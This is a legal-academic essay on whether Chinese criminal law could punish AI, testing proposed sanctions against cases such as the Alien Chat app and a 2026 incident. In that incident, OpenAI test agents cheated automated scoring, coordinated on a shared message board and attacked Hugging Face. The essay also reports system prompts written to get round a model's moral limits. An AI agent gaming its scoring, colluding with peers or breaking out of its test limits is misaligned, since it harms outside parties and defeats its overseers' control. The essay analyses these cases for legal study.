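Other opponents of AI responsibility criticized their own side's arguments. Ye complained that supporters were discussing future strong AI, while many critics responded by discussing the weak AI of the day. Feng Wenjie and Li Yongsheng (2020), in *AI刑事责任主体否定论的法理与哲理证成*, also reject the idea that AI can be an offender, but concede that earlier critics' arguments lacked force because they ignored the context of the supporters' claims. The charge of speculation has nevertheless persisted. Sun Jianwei (2026), in *法學學術期刊如何回應數字法學*, an article on law journals, reports that research on digital law is still often criticized as anti-intellectual or imaginary.

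### Security measures

Liu Renwen would let the state remove the danger an AI poses without blaming the AI. He draws on the theory of social defence, which bases the state's response on how dangerous an offender is, and on Huang's 2019 adaptation of it to technology. Huang would allow security measures against any AI that had caused harm or objectively threatened to, without requiring a court to ask whether the AI understood what it was doing. These measures would remove the danger by technical means.

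Liu Renwen suggests treating this as a security measure against a thing, a category that covers objects that encourage crime or remain dangerous after a crime. His conditions are narrower than Huang's. The AI must have seriously harmed people while running autonomously, and there must be evidence that it will continue to do so. The judicial authorities must also hear from technical experts before they act.

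In the trading case, a court would ask the experts whether the program was likely to manipulate the market again. If so, the court could order the same program modification that Liu Xianquan would impose as a penalty. If the danger had passed, the court would order nothing, however large the losses had been. China would probably need a new law for this, because Article 64 of the Criminal Law lets the state confiscate only banned items and an offender's own property used in a crime, and here the program belongs to a fund that committed no crime. Since the fund is innocent, the law should also let it contest the order and perhaps claim compensation. Liu Renwen does not discuss this.

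Two of the critics prefer rules for people. Liu Yanhong thinks technical standards for developers and users would be enough. Yu wants companies to make their algorithms explainable and check their data for flaws and bias, and would reduce or waive punishment for those that do so properly. But Yu accepts that these measures cannot cover what is beyond human control, and Liu Xianquan designed his penalties for those cases.

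If a court would order the same deletion as a punishment or as a security measure, calling it punishment adds a finding of guilt and a public condemnation. The finding of guilt makes a dangerous machine harder to stop, because a prosecutor would have to prove that the AI acted on its own consciousness and will, and there is no agreed test for that. Engineers have a better chance of showing that a system is likely to repeat what it did. If the prosecutor failed, the court would have to acquit, and the state would still need a security measure for the machine. Chinese law already takes this approach with people. Article 18 of the Criminal Law exempts some mentally ill people from responsibility but lets the government order compulsory treatment where necessary. A country that punished AI would therefore still need security measures, and those could be enough without the punishment.

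The value of condemnation depends on who can understand it. Ye quotes the criminal lawyers Sabine Gless and Thomas Weigend, who accept that people might see smashing a robot as blame for what it did, but point out that the robot would not. Condemning the robot might also draw attention away from the people who built or ran it.

Liu Xianquan's label is easier to defend if his premise is true and an AI can understand the law and choose to break it. Under Liu Renwen's scheme, a court could destroy such an AI because of what it might do next, much as the authorities put down a dangerous dog. Chinese law does not execute responsible people on that ground. It requires proof of guilt and a sentence that fits the offence, and a criminal trial would extend those protections to the AI. This is probably the best argument for Liu Xianquan's proposal, though he does not make it and argues instead from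 the protection of society. It holds only if the AI is conscious, and Ye says no machine can be.

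## Applying the sanctions to generative models and agents, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Liu Xianquan applied his scheme to it in a 2024 article. He presumes there that systems like ChatGPT may have free will, but still classes ChatGPT as weak AI, which his scheme treats as a tool. He does not regard this status as permanent. He repeats that neither its lifelessness, its lack of a human brain, nor the lack of a fitting penalty in itself rules out responsibility.

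The classification and the presumption are hard to reconcile. Liu needs a reason for calling ChatGPT a tool if it may already have free will, and the presumption does not apply yet if ChatGPT is only a tool. He probably means the presumption for ChatGPT's successors.

Liu's other recent proposals concern people and companies. *行刑二元* (2024), written with Dong Wenkai, recommends administrative rules for generative AI, including risk categories and a review before a system enters the market, followed by new criminal offences. Liu's 2025 privacy article proposes an offence of infringing privacy and clearer standards for negligence by platforms and technology providers.

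Liu's 2026 article on market manipulation comes closest to the old problem. He accepts that a trading system can decide without human interference, and he warns that generative AI might keep inventing ways to escape detection. But his test for human intent still depends on the system's design. A court would ask whether the trading strategy contains a module for disturbing the market, whether its settings go beyond what reasonable hedging requires, and whether the system includes a layer for human intervention. The system's later autonomous steps do not excuse someone who built in a generator of misleading signals.

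This test works when a human has put the manipulation into the program. It would not apply to anyone in the hypothetical trading case, where the program learned to manipulate the market by itself. Liu designed his 2019 sanctions for that situation, but he does not bring them back in 2026.

### An actor that is not an offender

The dispute over AI offenders continued without Liu. Ren Yanjun and Nie Ran (2024), in *强人工智能刑事责任主体资格的否定*, argue that punishing strong AI would achieve neither retribution nor prevention. Wu Yisen (2025), in *人工智能犯罪归责的行为主体论路径*, looks for a middle position. Wu thinks that those who would treat AI as an offender cannot say when their theory should start to apply, and that those who call AI a tool cannot fully account for its autonomy.

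Wu's solution is to separate the act from responsibility for it. An AI could commit the forbidden act without having criminal capacity, and the people behind it would be responsible. The law already treats children similarly. An adult who sends a ten-year-old to steal is guilty of theft, even though the child took the property and could not be convicted.

The practical advantage of Wu's approach is that courts could treat the AI as a participant and apply existing rules to the humans, such as those on participants who go beyond a common plan, negligent supervision, and when one person may rely on another to behave properly. But Wu counts an AI's conduct as an act only if the AI has autonomous awareness at the time, which brings back part of the problem of proof in Liu's proposal. A court also could not punish the AI under Wu's approach, so it could presumably modify or delete the system only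 as a security measure.

### Who is in court now

Chinese courts have dealt with crimes involving generative AI by convicting people. On 3 December 2026 the Shanghai First Intermediate People's Court decided the appeal of two people behind Alien Chat, an app that offered AI companions. The *Yangtse Evening Post* (2026) reports the facts from the first trial in *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判*. From May 2023 the defendants connected the app to a foreign language model. They wrote system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives along with a user's messages, to get around the model's moral limits. The app gained 116,000 registered users, and the 24,000 who paid brought in more than 3.6 million yuan. Police examiners classed 3,618 of 12,495 sampled conversation excerpts, about 29%, as obscene.

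The appeal court changed the offence from making obscene material for profit to making and disseminating it. It kept the sentences at four years and eighteen months, and the *Beijing News* reports that the judgment is final.

The defence had come close to blaming the model. According to HaystackID, a defence lawyer argued that the foreign model was inclined to give explicit replies anyway, and asked for experiments to check whether the same prompts always produced them. *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (*South China Morning Post*, 2026) reports that the court adjourned to seek expert opinions on the technology. Proof that the model was at fault might have helped the defendants, but under existing law the blame could only have shifted to other people or to nobody.

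A court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, heard the same kind of argument in a case that *Legal Daily* (2026) describes in *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑*. Six developers had turned a general model into a service that produced more than 370,000 still images, many of them obscene, for paying customers. The developers pointed out that customers chose the characters and typed the commands. The court held that customers could act only within the framework the developers had built, and sentenced the six to prison terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months.

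The judge, Zhu Zhanglin, explained that a general model with safety filters is not in itself a tool of crime, and that developers who turn it into one are the makers of what it produces. Liu's rule for weak AI leads to the same result. Zhu also warned that judging such cases by the number of images alone would overstate their seriousness, because AI can produce images in bulk. A court using Liu's scheme would face that difficulty too, since he grades his sanctions by harm.

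An algorithm engineer in Beijing deleted 89 terabytes of a company's AI models and training data to free server space for personal use, according to the OECD's *Engineer Deliberately Deletes 89TB of AI Data, Halting Company Projects* (2026). A Beijing court sentenced the engineer to five years and ten months in prison, and the engineer had to pay the company more than 204,000 yuan, as the Daily News reports in *Beijing Engineer Sentenced to Five Years for Deleting 89TB*. Liu's penalty of program deletion would do roughly the same thing to an offending AI, but in this case the legal victim was the company. A Beijing court has also used unfair competition law to protect a company's model structure and parameters from a competitor, according to the OECD's *China's First AI Model Infringement Case* (2026). A judge who sentenced a model to deletion would therefore destroy something that Chinese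 courts already protect for its owner.

American authorities have likewise taken legal action against companies. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These agents use a model and software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he dismisses the idea of "rogue" AI as science fiction. He argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

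The suit is civil. Bonta wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesman, who replied that Bonta appeared to be singling out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. Florida's attorney general had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over alleged harms from ChatGPT, and neither state is suing an AI.

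US regulators' orders to delete models have also been addressed to companies. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about face recognition and about what happened to their photos when they closed their accounts. The settlement required the company to delete data, as well as the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 the FTC reached a similar settlement with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over data it had collected from children without their parents' consent.

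The FTC wanted to stop companies from keeping what they had gained by misusing data, so a model could be subject to deletion even if it worked perfectly and harmed nobody. Liu, by contrast, would delete a program on the ground that the program itself chose to do wrong.

### Deleting data after training

The FTC's orders covered models as well as data, and Liu's first sanction, deleting data, needs to cover both too. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output. If, after training, a court deleted every text a language model had learned from, the model would still answer exactly as before. Liu has not applied his sanctions to current models, so the applications here are not his, and they leave aside his view that such models are only tools.

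A court could order the owner to train a new model without the offending data, which is expensive, or to use machine unlearning, which changes the weights to remove the influence of particular data. *从失范到规范* (Liu Xuerong, 2024) recommends unlearning as a tool for regulators, but the results of unlearning have been fragile. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2025) tested unlearning methods meant to keep the model useful. On average, the models retained 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, and 83% after they were compressed by storing each weight in four bits. The unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding them largely cancelled the change.

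Owners routinely compress models in this way to run them on cheaper hardware, and could therefore accidentally undo a sentence of data deletion. A court would have to test every version of the model in use and retest whenever the owner changed it.

Removing data before training works better. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered material about biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The resulting models resisted later training on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of that kind of material, but they could still use such information when it was supplied in a prompt. A court also could not apply this method to the offending model, which would already be trained by the time of a trial. Training a replacement on filtered data amounts to deleting the offending model and building a different one.

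Data deletion makes most sense where the harmful conduct depends on data outside the weights. In the Alien Chat case, deleting the system prompts would have removed the instructions that permitted explicit content, though that may not have been enough if the defence was right about the underlying model. Deletion could also remove an agent's saved notes or passwords it has obtained. Such deletion is ordinary maintenance, and its effect lasts only until someone writes a new prompt or the agent finds the information again.

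### Changing a model's conduct

Most language models do not change their weights while people use them, so Liu's sanction of program modification would have little continuing learning to limit. It would have to mean retraining the model or restricting what it can access.

Evidence on retraining is mixed. *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), by Kutasov and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, reports experiments on the company's older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero in a test built on fictional dilemmas. Training it directly on cases like those in the test also improved its test score, but not its results in separate audits.

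That difference would matter in court. The obvious way to correct a convicted model is to train it on situations resembling its offence, and the obvious check is to put it in those situations again. A model could pass that check and behave no better elsewhere. Judges would need tests unlike the training, and even a good result on those might not be conclusive. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that alignment training, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend, "often generalizes poorly".

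The experiments give more support to Liu's proposal to re-enter ethical rules in robots with bodies. Kutasov and colleagues also got improvements by training models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Teaching a model the reasons for its rules can evidently change its conduct in situations the training did not cover, though a judge could not know in advance how far the change would extend.

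Restricting a model's access to tools, networks and data is simpler to describe and inspect. It also matches Liu's definition more closely, because it does not depend on how the model tends to behave. However, it works only if the model cannot get past the barriers. OpenAI, for example, had meant to isolate the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

### Copies, published weights and evidence

Deleting a program works as a penalty only if someone controls every copy. A company that keeps its weights private may be able to delete them all, including backups, but it loses that ability once it publishes them. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, and anyone could download them. A Chinese court could order DeepSeek to erase its own files, but the court could not recover copies held abroad.

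Deciding what counts as a copy would also be difficult. DeepSeek trained six smaller models on R1's output, starting from models made by Alibaba and Meta. These smaller models reproduce some of R1's abilities but do not contain its weights. If R1 had committed an offence, an order to delete its program would leave them in place, while an order covering everything trained on its output would destroy systems that had committed no offence.

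Deletion can also destroy evidence. The Alien Chat defence wanted to run experiments on the model to find out what had caused its replies. OpenAI told investigators of the Hugging Face attack that the main model involved was unavailable even to its own researchers, so the investigators could not question it. Taking a model out of use while keeping its weights would avoid this problem. This measure is closer to Hallevy's substitute for imprisonment than to anything Liu proposes for software.

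### Seven hundred agents

Liu writes as if one AI will commit each offence, alone or with human accomplices, but hundreds of AIs took part in the Hugging Face attack. The fullest account of the attack is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

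OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and the agents assigned them began looking for ways to cheat the automated scoring. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 came to share a message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

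METR found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected the results to help the other agents cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it.

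This looks like the capacity to recognise and control, since one agent wrote in its reasoning that the conduct was wrong and another in a similar position held back. But written reasoning does not prove consciousness, which Liu also requires. The agents' independence is also debatable, because they broke the test's limits in pursuit of a passing score, a goal the test had given them. Liu's criterion of whether an AI acts outside its programming is hard to apply to a model whose conduct comes from training, because no written program sets the limits of permitted conduct.

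If a court nevertheless decided that the agents were strong AI, it could first try to convict them individually. Chinese law has suitable rules, since Article 26 of the Criminal Law treats the organisers of a criminal group as principal offenders and Article 27 provides for lighter punishment of those with minor roles. The agents did have different roles. One coordinator sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work from it, directly or through others.

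But an agent of this kind exists only while it runs. The runs of all the central coordinators that METR identified had ended by the morning of 12 July, nine days before OpenAI announced the incident. If the records survive, engineers might be able to restart the same model from where a coordinator stopped. Restarting it in order to punish it would be odd, and nobody could be confident that the restarted agent was the original offender.

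The group is another candidate, though Liu's comparison with organisations may fit it only in part. The agents divided up work, recruited helpers and developed rules for shared equipment, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. But the group had no legal existence, no property and no fixed membership. Erasing the message board would have been the closest equivalent to deleting its data. That would probably have disrupted the attack, though the agents also communicated in other ways and had set up another board about five hours before the main one.

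The model is the best of the three targets for prevention, because it outlasts any one run and changing its weights would affect every later agent that used it. But two models were involved. Most of the activity came from an internal OpenAI model and about 5% from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation. Punishing either model would also affect agents that had done nothing wrong. METR's team used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records of the attack, so deleting that model as an accomplice in July would have taken away the investigators' main tool in August.

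In the Hugging Face attack, any understanding and choice of the kind Liu requires belonged to particular runs, but the program a court could modify or delete was the model they shared. Convicting the model would mean treating it as guilty of everything its agents did, even though one agent refused and others acted against its choice. Holding OpenAI responsible for how it tested the model does not require a court to decide whether the offender was the model or particular runs of it.
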